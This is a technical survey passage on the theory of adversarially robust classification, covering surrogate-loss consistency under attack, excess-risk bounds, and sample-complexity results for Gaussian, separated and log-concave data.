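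Experimental results on the role of dimension are also mixed. Yin and colleagues found that the robust gap grew with the input dimension in their MNIST experiments. Chu repeated the comparison in 2026 with 1,000 training images at 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. For a convolutional network, the gap was sometimes larger at 196 pixels than at 3,136. These experiments used a one-step attack, which can miss harmful perturbations, and enlarging an image adds pixels without adding information. The results do not contradict the √d lower bound, which applies to the complexity of a whole class rather than the gap of any one trained network.

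## From a small surrogate risk to a small robust error

Rademacher bounds limit how far a trained classifier's surrogate robust risk can exceed the lowest in its class, but they do not show whether its robust error is also close to the lowest possible. Without an attack, a small excess surrogate risk implies a small excess error for the hinge, logistic and most other convex losses. Under attack, this implication fails for every convex loss on some distributions, and whether it holds depends on how often the attacker can make both labels equally likely given the perturbed input.

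### Why the pointwise argument fails

Let f(x) again be a score whose sign is the predicted label, with 0 counting as −1. If the score at x is a and the chance of label +1 there is η, the expected surrogate loss is

ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a),

where φ is a decreasing function of the margin. Let L(η) be the lowest value of this expression over all scores a. Without an attack, the surrogate risk is the average of these expected losses, so we can minimise it one input at a time. If φ is convex and has a negative slope at 0, the best score at each input has the sign of η − 1/2, which gives the best label.

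The ε-balls around examples with opposite labels can overlap, and at a shared point, a score that favours one label counts against the other. Suppose the data lie at −1 and +1 with equal probability, each point's label is its sign, and ε = 1.5. The attacker can move both points to 0, so the lowest robust error is 0.5. The logistic loss is convex, so the same attack keeps the robust logistic risk at or above φ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A score of 0 everywhere reaches both minima.

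| Score for x > 0 | Score for x ≤ 0 | Robust logistic risk | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.744 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.698 | 1 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.694 | 1 |

The last three classifiers label both data points correctly, but the attacker can push either point across 0. As the scores shrink, the logistic risk approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at 1. Adversarial training won't necessarily produce such a classifier, but a low surrogate risk doesn't rule one out.

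### Convex losses and ties

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, found this problem for linear models. They studied calibration, the property that a nearly minimal surrogate loss at a single input implies a nearly minimal robust 0-1 loss there. No convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack. When η is close to one half, a convex loss favours scores near 0, which an attacker can flip most easily.

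*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank, Mao et al., 2021) showed that minimising even a calibrated loss over a whole distribution can fail to minimise the robust error. We need a stronger property, adversarial consistency, which means that any sequence of functions that drives the surrogate robust risk to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui, Pinot et al., 2022) proved that no convex loss of the margin has this property for every distribution.

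A year later, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, determined exactly which losses do. They allow any classifier and assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and tends to 0 for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

L(1/2) < φ(0).

In words, when the two labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of 0. Convex losses never satisfy this, because the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is at least φ(0). The ramp loss satisfies it, because at a tie a score of ρ has expected loss 1/2 and a score of 0 has expected loss 1. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^a) is not convex but still fails, because its expected loss at a tie is 1/2 for every score. Shifting it to the right makes it consistent.

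The proof uses a duality between classifier and attacker. The lowest robust risk equals the highest Bayes risk that an attacker can create by moving the points of each class by at most ε. Let P* be the distribution that this optimal attack produces, and let η* be the chance of label +1 under P*. In the example, P* puts both points at 0, so η* = 1/2. The surrogate risk has a matching duality.

A sequence of functions that minimises the surrogate robust risk must therefore minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on P*, and no other attack can raise its surrogate loss much more than the optimal attack does. Another attack might still raise the 0-1 loss far more, but only where the scores approach 0, because a tiny change in score can flip the label there. The condition L(1/2) < φ(0) keeps the scores away from 0.

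For the ramp loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also give an explicit bound. Let R* now be the lowest robust risk of any classifier, and let s be the excess surrogate robust risk over the lowest value that any function can reach. Then

R(f) − R* ≤ s.

Both losses have L(η) = min(η, 1 − η), so the lowest ramp risk equals R*. The ramp loss is also never below the 0-1 loss, so the inequality holds for any distribution. But the ramp loss is difficult to train with because it is flat for negative margins, which gives gradient descent no signal on examples that the attacker can make the model misclassify.

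These results compare f with all classifiers. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, reports that Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved an explicit bound in 2023 for a modified ramp loss within restricted classes. It is an open problem whether Frank's bounds could sharpen such results.

### Uniqueness of the best robust classifier

A convex loss can still be consistent for a particular distribution. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that for data with a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack stays consistent under attack if and only if the best robust classifier is essentially unique.

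Uniqueness is defined using the set of inputs that a classifier labels +1. Two optimal sets are equivalent if every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal. The best classifier is unique if all optimal sets are equivalent. In the two-point example, labelling everything +1 and labelling everything −1 are both optimal, but they are not equivalent, because the classifier that splits the line at 0 lies between them and has robust error 1. Spreading each point evenly over a short interval gives the data a density without changing this result.

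An equivalent condition is that some optimal attack creates no ties, meaning that η* equals 1/2 with probability 0. For two equally likely one-dimensional Gaussian classes with the same variance, this holds if and only if ε is less than half the distance between the means. At larger radii, the attacker can make the two classes coincide. If the classes instead have the same mean and different variances, the best robust classifier is unique for every ε.

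A unique Bayes classifier does not guarantee a unique robust one, even for small attacks. Frank's *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) contains a distribution whose Bayes classifier is unique but whose robust classifier is not unique for any ε > 0. In more than one dimension, there is no general method for checking whether the robust classifier is unique.

### Frank's risk bounds

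Consistency does not determine how fast R(f) − R* shrinks as the excess surrogate risk s goes to zero. Frank's 2025 paper gives three inequalities relating these two quantities under different assumptions about P*.

The simplest case is R* = 0. It occurs, for example, when the two classes are more than 2ε apart. Then

R(f) − R* ≤ s / φ(0).

This inequality holds because the worst-case surrogate loss is at least φ(0) whenever an attack causes an error. The factor 1/φ(0) is 1 for the hinge loss and 1.44 for the logistic loss.

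The second bound applies when labels remain predictable after the attack. Suppose that for some optimal attack on the surrogate risk, |η* − 1/2| is at least g with probability 1, and that L(1/2 − g) < φ(0). Then

R(f) − R* ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) · s / ( φ(0) − L(1/2 − g) ).

Suppose the optimal attack moves an example with label +1 to x′, and the classifier is correct at x′ but wrong elsewhere in the ball. If the score at x′ is high, the surrogate loss varies a lot within the ball, which adds to s. If the score is low, it is too small for an input whose label probability is far from 1/2, which also adds to s. Balancing the two cases gives the factor (3 + √5)/2, about 2.62, which Frank notes may not be the best possible.

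| Gap g after the attack | Factor multiplying s, hinge | Factor multiplying s, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 130 |

For small g, the factor grows like 1/g for the hinge loss and 1/g² for the logistic loss. A gap in the original data is not enough, because the attack can remove it. In the two-point example, the labels have no noise, so the gap is 1/2 before the attack, but it is 0 afterwards. The gap survives if η is 1/4 on one interval and 3/4 on another, X is uniform over the two, and the intervals are at least 2ε apart. The optimal attack then leaves the data unchanged, and g = 0.25.

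Frank's third bound requires only that L(1/2) = φ(0) and that the best robust classifier is unique. Choose an optimal attack on the surrogate risk that creates no ties. Let h(t) be the probability that |η* − 1/2| is at most t, let H be the smallest concave function that is never below h, and let

Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − L( (1 + θ)/2 ), with q = Ψ⁻¹( min(s/6, φ(0)) ).

Then

R(f) − R* ≤ 6 [ q + √( 2e·H(q)·ln(1/(2H(q))) ) ]

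as long as H(q) ≤ 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18. For larger H(q), the square root must be replaced by 1, and the bound is vacuous. (Frank's formula takes the smaller of 1 and the square root throughout, but the proof does not support this when H(q) is larger.)

### A sharper bound from the same proof

The argument behind the second bound works separately for each example, so we can apply it only to those that the attack moves to inputs with |η* − 1/2| at least t. On the remaining examples, the contribution to the excess robust risk is at most (1 + 2t)h(t). For every t between 0 and 1/2, this gives

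R(f) − R* ≤ (1 + 2t)h(t) + 2.62·s / ( φ(0) − L(1/2 − t) ).

The first term shrinks as t falls and the second grows, so we can choose t to balance them. Suppose P* satisfies the margin condition with exponent α, so that h(t) is at most a constant times t^α. The denominator is 2t for the hinge loss and at least 2t² for the logistic loss. The best choice of t then gives a bound of order s^(α/(1+α)) for the hinge loss and s^(α/(2+α)) for the logistic loss.

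If s falls like 1/√n, the rates are as follows.

| Condition on P* | Loss | Rate of the excess robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ramp | n^(−1/2) |
| R* = 0, or a gap g > 0 | Hinge or logistic | n^(−1/2) |
| Margin exponent α | Hinge | n^(−α/(2+2α)) |
| Margin exponent α | Logistic | n^(−α/(4+2α)) |

For two Gaussian classes with equal variance and ε below half the distance between the means, α = 1. The rates are then n^(−1/4) for the hinge loss and n^(−1/6) for the logistic loss. Frank's third bound gives n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/8) respectively, each with an extra factor of √(ln n). This bound does not improve when α exceeds 1, because a concave H cannot fall below 2t.

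The constants in these bounds also matter. With Gaussian means of ±0.75, a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.25, Frank's third bound limits the excess robust risk to about 0.80 when the excess hinge risk is 0.001, and the sharper bound limits it to about 0.12. A constant classifier has an excess robust risk of only 0.19, so either bound is informative only when the hinge risk is very close to its minimum.

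These rates also require the class to contain functions whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum over all functions. A Rademacher bound controls only estimation error, but s also includes approximation error and optimisation error. If no linear score has surrogate risk within 0.05 of that minimum, s stays above 0.05 for every n. Frank leaves open how the surrogate bounds interact with sample complexity and whether the bounds are optimal.

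### Linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes

Approximation error matters less when the surrogate and the 0-1 loss have the same minimiser within the hypothesis class. Theorem 7.1 of Dobriban and colleagues gives such a case for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes. A direct calculation shows the roles of the class balance and the bias, which is the threshold c of the linear score.

Suppose that the inputs with label y have mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. Write the weights as r·u, where u has Euclidean length 1. With no bias, the smallest margin under attack is Gaussian with mean r·M(u) and standard deviation rσ, where

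M(u) = u·μ − ε‖u‖*.

This distribution is the same for both labels, so class balance does not matter. For every r > 0, a larger M(u) lowers both the robust error and the expected loss of any decreasing surrogate. Minimising a convex loss with a negative slope at 0 therefore gives the best direction, provided some direction has M(u) > 0. If none does, the minimum is at w = 0. For Euclidean attacks, such a direction exists exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means, which is also the condition in Frank's uniqueness result.

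If the classifier may have a bias, equal class proportions are enough, because a convex loss and the 0-1 loss are then both minimised with the threshold at the midpoint. With unequal classes, the result depends on the loss. Take one dimension with σ = 1 and μ − ε = 1, and let 5% of the examples have label +1. A constant score minimises the hinge loss and has robust error 0.05, although a threshold at 1.47 has robust error 0.040. Minimising the logistic loss gives that threshold, because the log-odds of the two attacked classes are linear in x. The hinge loss fails in the same way without an attack if the means are ±1, so the class imbalance causes the failure here.

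### Choosing the threshold after training

The classifiers in the two-point example fail only because they switch labels at a score of exactly 0. With any threshold above 0.1 or below −0.1, all of them become constant and reach the optimal robust error of 0.5. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, proved that choosing the threshold well solves the problem for every distribution on a bounded set. For the logistic loss, the best threshold c satisfies

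R(f − c) − R* ≤ 1.23·√s.

They first rewrite the surrogate robust risk as an integral over thresholds. At each threshold c, the integrand is a robust 0-1 risk that weights errors on label +1 by −φ′(c) and errors on label −1 by −φ′(−c). Near c = 0, the two weights are almost equal. A function with a small surrogate excess must therefore have nearly optimal robust error at most thresholds near 0, though perhaps not at 0 itself.

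If s falls like 1/√n, the rate is n^(−1/4) without any condition on ties. This is faster than the n^(−1/6) rate above for the logistic loss with its threshold fixed at 0. A learner can choose the threshold c on a fresh sample. An attack succeeds on an example with label +1 if the lowest score in its ball is at or below c, and on one with label −1 if the highest score is above c. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then bounds the error for all thresholds at once, so m fresh examples add an excess of order only 1/√m. The learner must compute the exact lowest and highest scores, which is hard for a neural network.

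### Early-stopped training of a shallow network

Li and Telgarsky also bound s for a network trained by gradient descent. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and training changes only that layer's weights. At each step, an ideal adversary supplies the worst perturbation of every training example. Training stops once the weights have moved a set distance from their random starting values, and the learner keeps the weights with the lowest training risk up to that point.

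The network is almost linear in its weights when they are close to their starting values, so Li and Telgarsky can show that gradient descent does nearly as well on the training set as any reference network within the allowed distance. The short distance also keeps the Rademacher complexity low. The main term that the attack adds to it grows like √(ε₂m/n), where ε₂ is the greatest Euclidean length of a perturbation, so the number of hidden units, m, must grow more slowly than n.

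To bring the surrogate risk within order τ of the lowest value for any function, the theorem needs a reference network of some complexity B that comes that close. With d fixed and logarithms ignored, the sufficient sizes are

m of order (B/τ)⁸ and n of order ε₂(B/τ)¹⁰,

for an attack of fixed size and small τ. Halving τ thus takes about 1,000 times as much data, even if B stays the same, and B may grow as τ shrinks. Because the threshold bound contains √s, halving the guaranteed excess robust error takes about a million times as much.

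The guarantee covers every distribution on the unit ball, including ones with noisy labels, and applies to very general perturbation sets. But the stopping rule requires knowing B, and the proof assumes the search finds the worst perturbation. Li and Telgarsky point out that their stopping time probably comes long before robust overfitting begins.

### Deep networks that only approximate the target

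Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, study deep ReLU networks and assume that the learner finds the exact minimiser of the empirical surrogate robust risk. The inputs lie in the unit cube, the attack is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, and the loss changes at a bounded rate. They compare the learned network with the best function of smoothness β ≥ 1, which need not be a network.

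The main choice is a limit K on how steep the network can be. A larger K brings the approximation error down, roughly like K^(−β/(d+1)), but it requires a larger network, which raises the estimation error. With K of order n^((d+1)/(2d+3β)), the excess surrogate robust risk is at most of order

n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + ε·n^(−(d+3β−1)/(2d+3β)),

up to logarithms. For d = 10 and β = 2, the first term is n^(−1/13), so halving it takes about 8,000 times as much data. The second term shrinks faster for any fixed ε. The proof gives no matching lower bound, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the rate is tight.

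Converting this into a bound on the robust 0-1 error takes two more assumptions. First, η(x) must stay at least a fixed distance from one half at every input. Second, some function of smoothness β must reach the lowest possible ordinary surrogate risk. With a suitable loss, such as the hinge loss, the excess robust error over the best of all classifiers is then at most of order

n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + ε,

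again up to logarithms. If η may come close to one half, their result covers only the ordinary error of the trained network.

The condition on η concerns the original data, whereas Frank's concerns the data after the attack. The two-point example satisfies the condition on η but violates Frank's. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound contains the term ε. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the network's robust error approaches the optimum for an attack of fixed size.

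The second assumption is also restrictive. Where both labels are possible, the best score for the hinge loss is +1 if η > 1/2 and −1 if η < 1/2. A smooth function can match these scores only if a region without data separates the two sets of inputs. For β = 1, Liu and colleagues limit the slope to 1, so the sets would have to be at least 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. No two points of the unit cube are more than 1 apart, so the hinge loss can satisfy the assumption only if the same label is more likely everywhere or the theorem allows steeper functions.

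## What Gaussian data buy, and what holds without them

Much of the theory of robust learning assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution. This assumption gives an exact formula for the robust risk of a linear classifier and improves the convergence rate from √(d/n) to d/n. It also led to the first proofs that robustness can require more data than ordinary accuracy. The same extra requirement also appears for separated classes that are not Gaussian.

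### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

In the two-class Gaussian model of the previous section, an input with label y has mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. Here the labels are equally likely, and the learner does not know μ. A linear classifier with weights w and no threshold then has robust risk

R(w) = Φ̄( (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

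*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied this model with ‖μ‖₂ = √d and σ at most a small multiple of d^(1/4). Setting w = yx from a single example (x, y) is then enough for an ordinary error below 1%. These weights are μ plus noise. The noise is longer than μ, but it points in a random direction and is almost orthogonal to μ, so w·μ is still close to d. Without an attack, the ratio inside Φ̄ is about √d/σ², which is 4 when σ = d^(1/4)/2.

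An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the numerator. Noise across the d coordinates adds about 0.8σd to ‖w‖₁, so the attack cancels w·μ once εσ is somewhat above 1. Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the average resists the attack once n is of order ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice for a robust error of 1% when ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ε, one example is enough.

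The next table applies the formula to a typical sample with σ = d^(1/4)/2, ε = 0.25 and every coordinate of μ equal to 1.

| Dimension d | Examples n | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.006% | 19% |
| 3,072 | 2 | below 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.003% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | below 0.0001% | 0.8% |

### Why a better learner would not help

Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every learner, not just averaging. They draw μ at random from a standard Gaussian, so its length is about √d. After seeing the sample, a learner can know no more about μ than its conditional distribution, which is a Gaussian centred at some vector m. A new example with label y = ±1 is then Gaussian with mean ym, and its covariance is the same for both labels.

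If every coordinate of m is at most ε in size, the attacker can subtract m from examples in the first class and add it to those in the second. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at 0, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The coordinates of m have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that size. With σ proportional to d^(1/4), the attack works as long as n is at most a constant times ε²√d / ln d. Up to that sample size, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

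The attacker can compute m from the sample alone, so the same perturbation works against every classifier that any learner could fit to it. Ordinary classification remains easy because it adds up weak evidence from all d coordinates, but the attacker can erase that evidence because it is weak in each coordinate.

The bound's constants matter in moderate dimensions. With σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 0.25, it guarantees a robust error of at most 1/4 after one example only when d exceeds about three million. For image-sized inputs, the theorem shows how the number of examples needed grows but gives no useful estimate of that number.

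The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the distribution. In a second model, each coordinate of x is −1 or +1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, at the attack radii they can withstand. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 undoes any ℓ∞ attack of radius below 1 and needs only one example.

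### Image experiments and unlabelled data

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same effect in the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the last of which contains more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits. They trained convolutional networks on nested subsets of increasing size, and for each subset size and test radius they kept the best result over several training radii and network sizes. The networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

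Rounding also helped on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. A fixed thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy there, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. These 2018 experiments used one family of attacks. They are consistent with the theory but do not show that the Gaussian mechanism causes the gap in real images.

Unlabelled data can supply much of what is missing. A learner can fit a first classifier to its labelled examples, use it to label other inputs, and average over those. Several groups showed in 2019 that this achieves high robust accuracy in the Gaussian model with no more labelled data than ordinary learning needs. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Alignment* that about √d unlabelled points close the gap for an estimator of this kind. Their theorem concerns additional inputs from the same distribution,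 whereas in practice methods of this type often use altered copies of the training images, which are not independent draws.

### The minimax rate for Gaussian classes

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, replaced these special settings with a general result. They allow any covariance matrix Σ and any attack norm, and the learner knows neither μ nor Σ. The difficulty of a problem depends on its adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

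S = 2 · min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ).

S is the distance between the two class means, in units of the noise, after the attacker has moved them as close together as possible. The lowest robust risk any classifier can achieve is Φ̄(S/2).

Problems that are equally easy without an attack can have very different values of S. Dan and colleagues compare two choices of μ, both of length 6, with Σ equal to the identity and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 6/√d. If all coordinates of μ are equal, the attacker can move both class means to 0, so S = 0 and the lowest robust risk is 1/2. If only one coordinate of μ is nonzero and d = 3,072, the lowest robust risk is about two in a billion.

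For problems with the same S, the minimax excess robust risk is of order

e^(−S²/8) · d/n,

up to factors that are small compared with the exponential when S is large. The benchmark is the best of all classifiers under attack. The learner that achieves the rate is not RERM. It estimates μ and Σ from the sample, solves the minimisation above with the estimates to get ẑ, and uses the weights Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ). The estimate Σ̂ must be close to Σ, so the result describes samples well above d, whereas the gap of Schmidt and colleagues appears between 1 and about √d examples.

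The first step of the upper bound requires Gaussian data. For Gaussian classes, w·x is Gaussian for every w, so the robust risk is Φ̄ of a single ratio determined by w, μ and Σ. An exact decomposition then shows that the ratio for the learned weights falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of the squared estimation error. The estimates of μ and Σ are off by about √(d/n), so the shortfall is at most of order d/n. With other distributions, the shape of the distribution of w·x can change with w, and the formula for the risk no longer holds.

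The lower bound instead uses the fact that an attacker who shifts the class means by z turns one pair of Gaussians into another. Robust learning is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning with the means moved closer together, and a known lower bound for ordinary Gaussian classification completes the proof.

When Σ is the identity and the attack is Euclidean, the robust rate is larger than the ordinary one by a factor of about exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). The corresponding approximation in the paper has the opposite sign. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, the factor is 1.3 at ε = 0.1 and 12 at ε = 1. It can be exponential in d when both the signal and the attack are strong enough.

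But the lowest achievable risk also rises by a factor of 17 at ε = 1, from 0.0013 to 0.023. So relative to its lowest achievable risk, the robust task is no harder to learn in this example. Its excess risk is larger because more inputs lie close to the boundary after the attack.

Averaging yx, as Schmidt and colleagues did, does not generally achieve this rate, because the average converges to μ, which may not be the best robust direction under an ℓ∞ attack. In a 50-dimensional simulation by Dan and colleagues, the average's excess robust risk levelled off above zero, while the plug-in learner's kept falling. According to Zhang and colleagues, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) worked out the exact limits for adversarially trained linear classifiers when d and n grow in proportion.

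Gaussian data also allow exact statements about the best classifier. Dobriban and colleagues prove that with two equally common classes, equal variance in every direction and a Euclidean attack, the ordinary Bayes classifier also minimises the robust risk. When one class is more common, no classifier minimises both the standard and the robust risk. For example, in one dimension with means ±1.5, standard deviation 1 and 20% of examples labelled +1, the best threshold is 0.46 without an attack and 0.69 at ε = 0.5. With three classes whose means lie on a line, the best robust classifier may never predict the middle class, and a small change in the parameters can make it abruptly start or stop predicting that class.

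### Separated classes of any shape

In the Gaussian model, the two classes overlap, and the attack raises the lowest achievable risk. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, asked whether robust learning still needs more samples than standard learning when some half-space has robust risk 0. They placed no other restriction on the shape of the distribution.

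Let ρ be the Euclidean diameter of the data divided by the distance from the data to the best separating hyperplane. A classical result bounds the expected ordinary error of the maximum-margin classifier by a constant times ρ²/n, whatever the dimension d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for every learner, every n and every limit on ρ above 20, there is a separable distribution within that limit on which the learner's expected robust risk is at least a constant times d/n. The result covers every ℓp attack with p > 1.

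In the hard distributions, the classes are just far enough apart that only one hyperplane stays more than ε from all the data. To find it, a robust learner needs examples near the edges of both classes, and the number required grows with d. An ordinary learner can use any hyperplane in the gap, and a few examples are enough to find one.

If the gap is wider than the attack requires, the dimension can drop out again. Enlarge both classes by ε, and let ρ_ε be the Euclidean diameter of the enlarged data divided by their distance to the best separating hyperplane. Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the expected robust risk by a constant times ρ_ε²/n for a simple variant of the perceptron:

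1. Start with w = 0 and take the training examples one at a time.
2. For each example, compute the perturbation z that gives the lowest margin under the current w.
3. If that margin is 0 or less, add yz to w.

If the separating hyperplane passes through the origin, the standard perceptron argument shows that the learner makes at most (R/γ)² updates, where R is the length of the longest perturbed input and γ is the distance from the enlarged classes to the hyperplane. Each example is new when the learner tests its current classifier on it, so the expected robust risk, averaged over the successive classifiers, is at most (R/γ)²/n.

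For a Euclidean attack on data with diameter 20ε, ρ_ε is 22 if the distance to the hyperplane is 2ε, and its square is 484. If the distance is only 1.1ε, the square is 48,400, and a bound of order d/n is better for d = 3,072. The 2026 bounds for votes over RERMs are of this order for half-spaces on all separable data, so the lower bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues is tight up to a constant.

The perceptron bound can depend on the dimension d under ℓ∞ attacks. The enlarged data contain ℓ∞ balls of Euclidean diameter 2ε√d, so ρ_ε² grows at least in proportion to ε²d if ε and the remaining distance to the hyperplane stay fixed.

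### Overlapping classes without a parametric model

When the classes may overlap and have any shape, exact RERM over half-spaces has excess robust risk of order √(d/n), but its objective jumps and has no useful gradient. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, replaces the jump with a smooth step. After rescaling w so that ‖w‖* = 1, the loss on an example with margin m is

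Q( (m − ε)/h ),

where Q falls smoothly from 1 to 0 and the bandwidth h controls how sharply. As h goes to 0, this becomes the robust 0-1 loss.

Smoothing matters only for examples whose margin is close to ε. The theorem limits how many there can be by assuming that the probability of a margin within t of any given value goes to 0 with t, uniformly over w. This small-ball assumption holds whenever each class has a density. If h shrinks fast enough as n grows, the excess over the best robust linear classifier is of order √(d ln n / n), for every attack norm and every radius at once.

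This is slightly worse than the rate of exact RERM, which needs no density. The advantage is that gradient methods can work on the objective, although it is still not convex. Dohmatob can guarantee only that the search reaches a stationary point, but in the experiments that point was always the global minimum. A smaller h brings the loss closer to the target loss but makes it less smooth.

Keeping the bandwidth h fixed does not work in general. In a two-dimensional Gaussian example with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, training with a sigmoid loss at h = 1 gave a classifier whose robust risk stayed above the best possible value as n grew. When h shrank as n grew, the robust risk converged to that value.

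Dohmatob also tested Gaussian vectors with every negative coordinate set to 0, and the robust risk again approached the optimum. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because each coordinate is 0 half the time and so, for some w, the margin is 0 with probability one half. This should do little harm when ε > 0, because smoothing changes the loss only near a margin of ε.

The rate √(d/n) is much slower than the Gaussian rate d/n. With d = 20 and n = 10,000, they are 0.045 and 0.002 respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can achieve the faster rate for all overlapping distributions.

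### Log-concave inputs and efficient algorithms

Assumptions on the inputs alone can make learning computationally feasible even when the labels are arbitrary, as in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025). The best known method for learning half-spaces with arbitrary label noise fits a polynomial and predicts its sign. Half-spaces are robust under log-concave inputs because only a share of order ε of the data lies within ε of any hyperplane, but the polynomial's sign may not be robust. For instance, the sign of a product of many coordinates changes so often that a constant share of inputs can be close to a boundary.

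The 2025 algorithm therefore limits how often random noise may change the prediction while it fits the polynomial. It then corrects the label of any input where noise changes the prediction too often. The accuracy and the number of examples are those given earlier, and the running time grows in the same way as the number of examples. The boundary susceptibility is at most a constant times ε + τ. (The paper's informal main theorem omits the τ, but its abstract and a later theorem include it.)

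This correction can destroy more complicated classifiers. For example, it would erase a band between two parallel hyperplanes ε/100 apart, because noise moves almost every point in the band out of it. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, found a method that avoids this problem. Their benchmark is the class of all classifiers with boundary profile K, meaning that at most a fraction Kε of inputs lies within ε of the boundary, for every radius ε. For Gaussian inputs, K is a constant for balls, of order √(ln m) for intersections of m half-spaces, and of order d^(1/4) for convex sets.

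The algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a. Q(x, 0) is the prediction score, and a roughly represents distance to the boundary. The main constraint is that Q must rise with a at least as fast as it can change when x moves. Now take any y within ε of x. Moving from (x, ε) to (y, 0) lowers a by ε, and this outweighs any rise due to the change from x to y. Hence

Q(x, −ε) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, ε).

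All scores within the attacker's reach lie in this interval, so the learner does not have to search for the worst perturbation. A second constraint keeps the average length of the interval at order Kε. When the learner picks a random threshold between 0 and 1, the attacker can push the score across it only if the threshold falls in the interval. Both constraints are convex, but the final algorithm has to relax the first slightly and combine several thresholds. Lange and colleagues credit GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with the idea of the extra variable.

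For standard Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels, the learned classifier has boundary susceptibility of order Kε, and its ordinary error is at most τ above the lowest in the class. The running time is d to a power of order

K²/τ² + K⁴ε²/τ⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. When Kε is at most of order τ, this is about K²/τ². That matches a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, even when they do not have to be robust. In this range, robustness therefore adds little to the known computing cost. With K = 1, however, the exponent is about as large as for the half-space algorithm.

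The theorem is proved only for Gaussian inputs. Lange and colleagues extend it to strongly log-concave inputs, whose density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, by assuming that low-degree polynomials can approximate smooth functions well under such distributions. A recently announced result motivates this assumption.

Some assumption on the inputs is necessary for this class. Without one, the inputs could be drawn from exponentially many points, so far apart that every labelling of them is robust. The learner would then have to see a large share of the points.

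Both papers give guarantees for ordinary error and boundary susceptibility, whose sum is an upper bound on the robust risk. Setting τ = Kε bounds the robust risk by the lowest ordinary error in the class plus a term of order Kε, which more data cannot remove.

### Why the added cost disappears in worst-case bounds

The 2026 worst-case bounds for votes over RERMs show no increase in the number of examples needed for robustness, and Hanneke and Shaeiri point out the contrast with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they compare different things. The table gives the number of examples for half-spaces, ignoring constants and the confidence term.

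| Distributions the learner may face | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| All those with a half-space of robust risk 0 | d/τ | d/τ |
| The same, with the ratio ρ bounded | ρ²/τ | d/τ |
| Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, 1% error | 1 | ε²√d, up to a logarithm |

The first row compares the worst cases for learning with and without an attack. Ordinary learning is hard on some distributions, such as those where the gap between the classes is tiny relative to the diameter of the data. The 2026 theorem shows that an attack raises the worst-case sample requirement by at most a constant factor.

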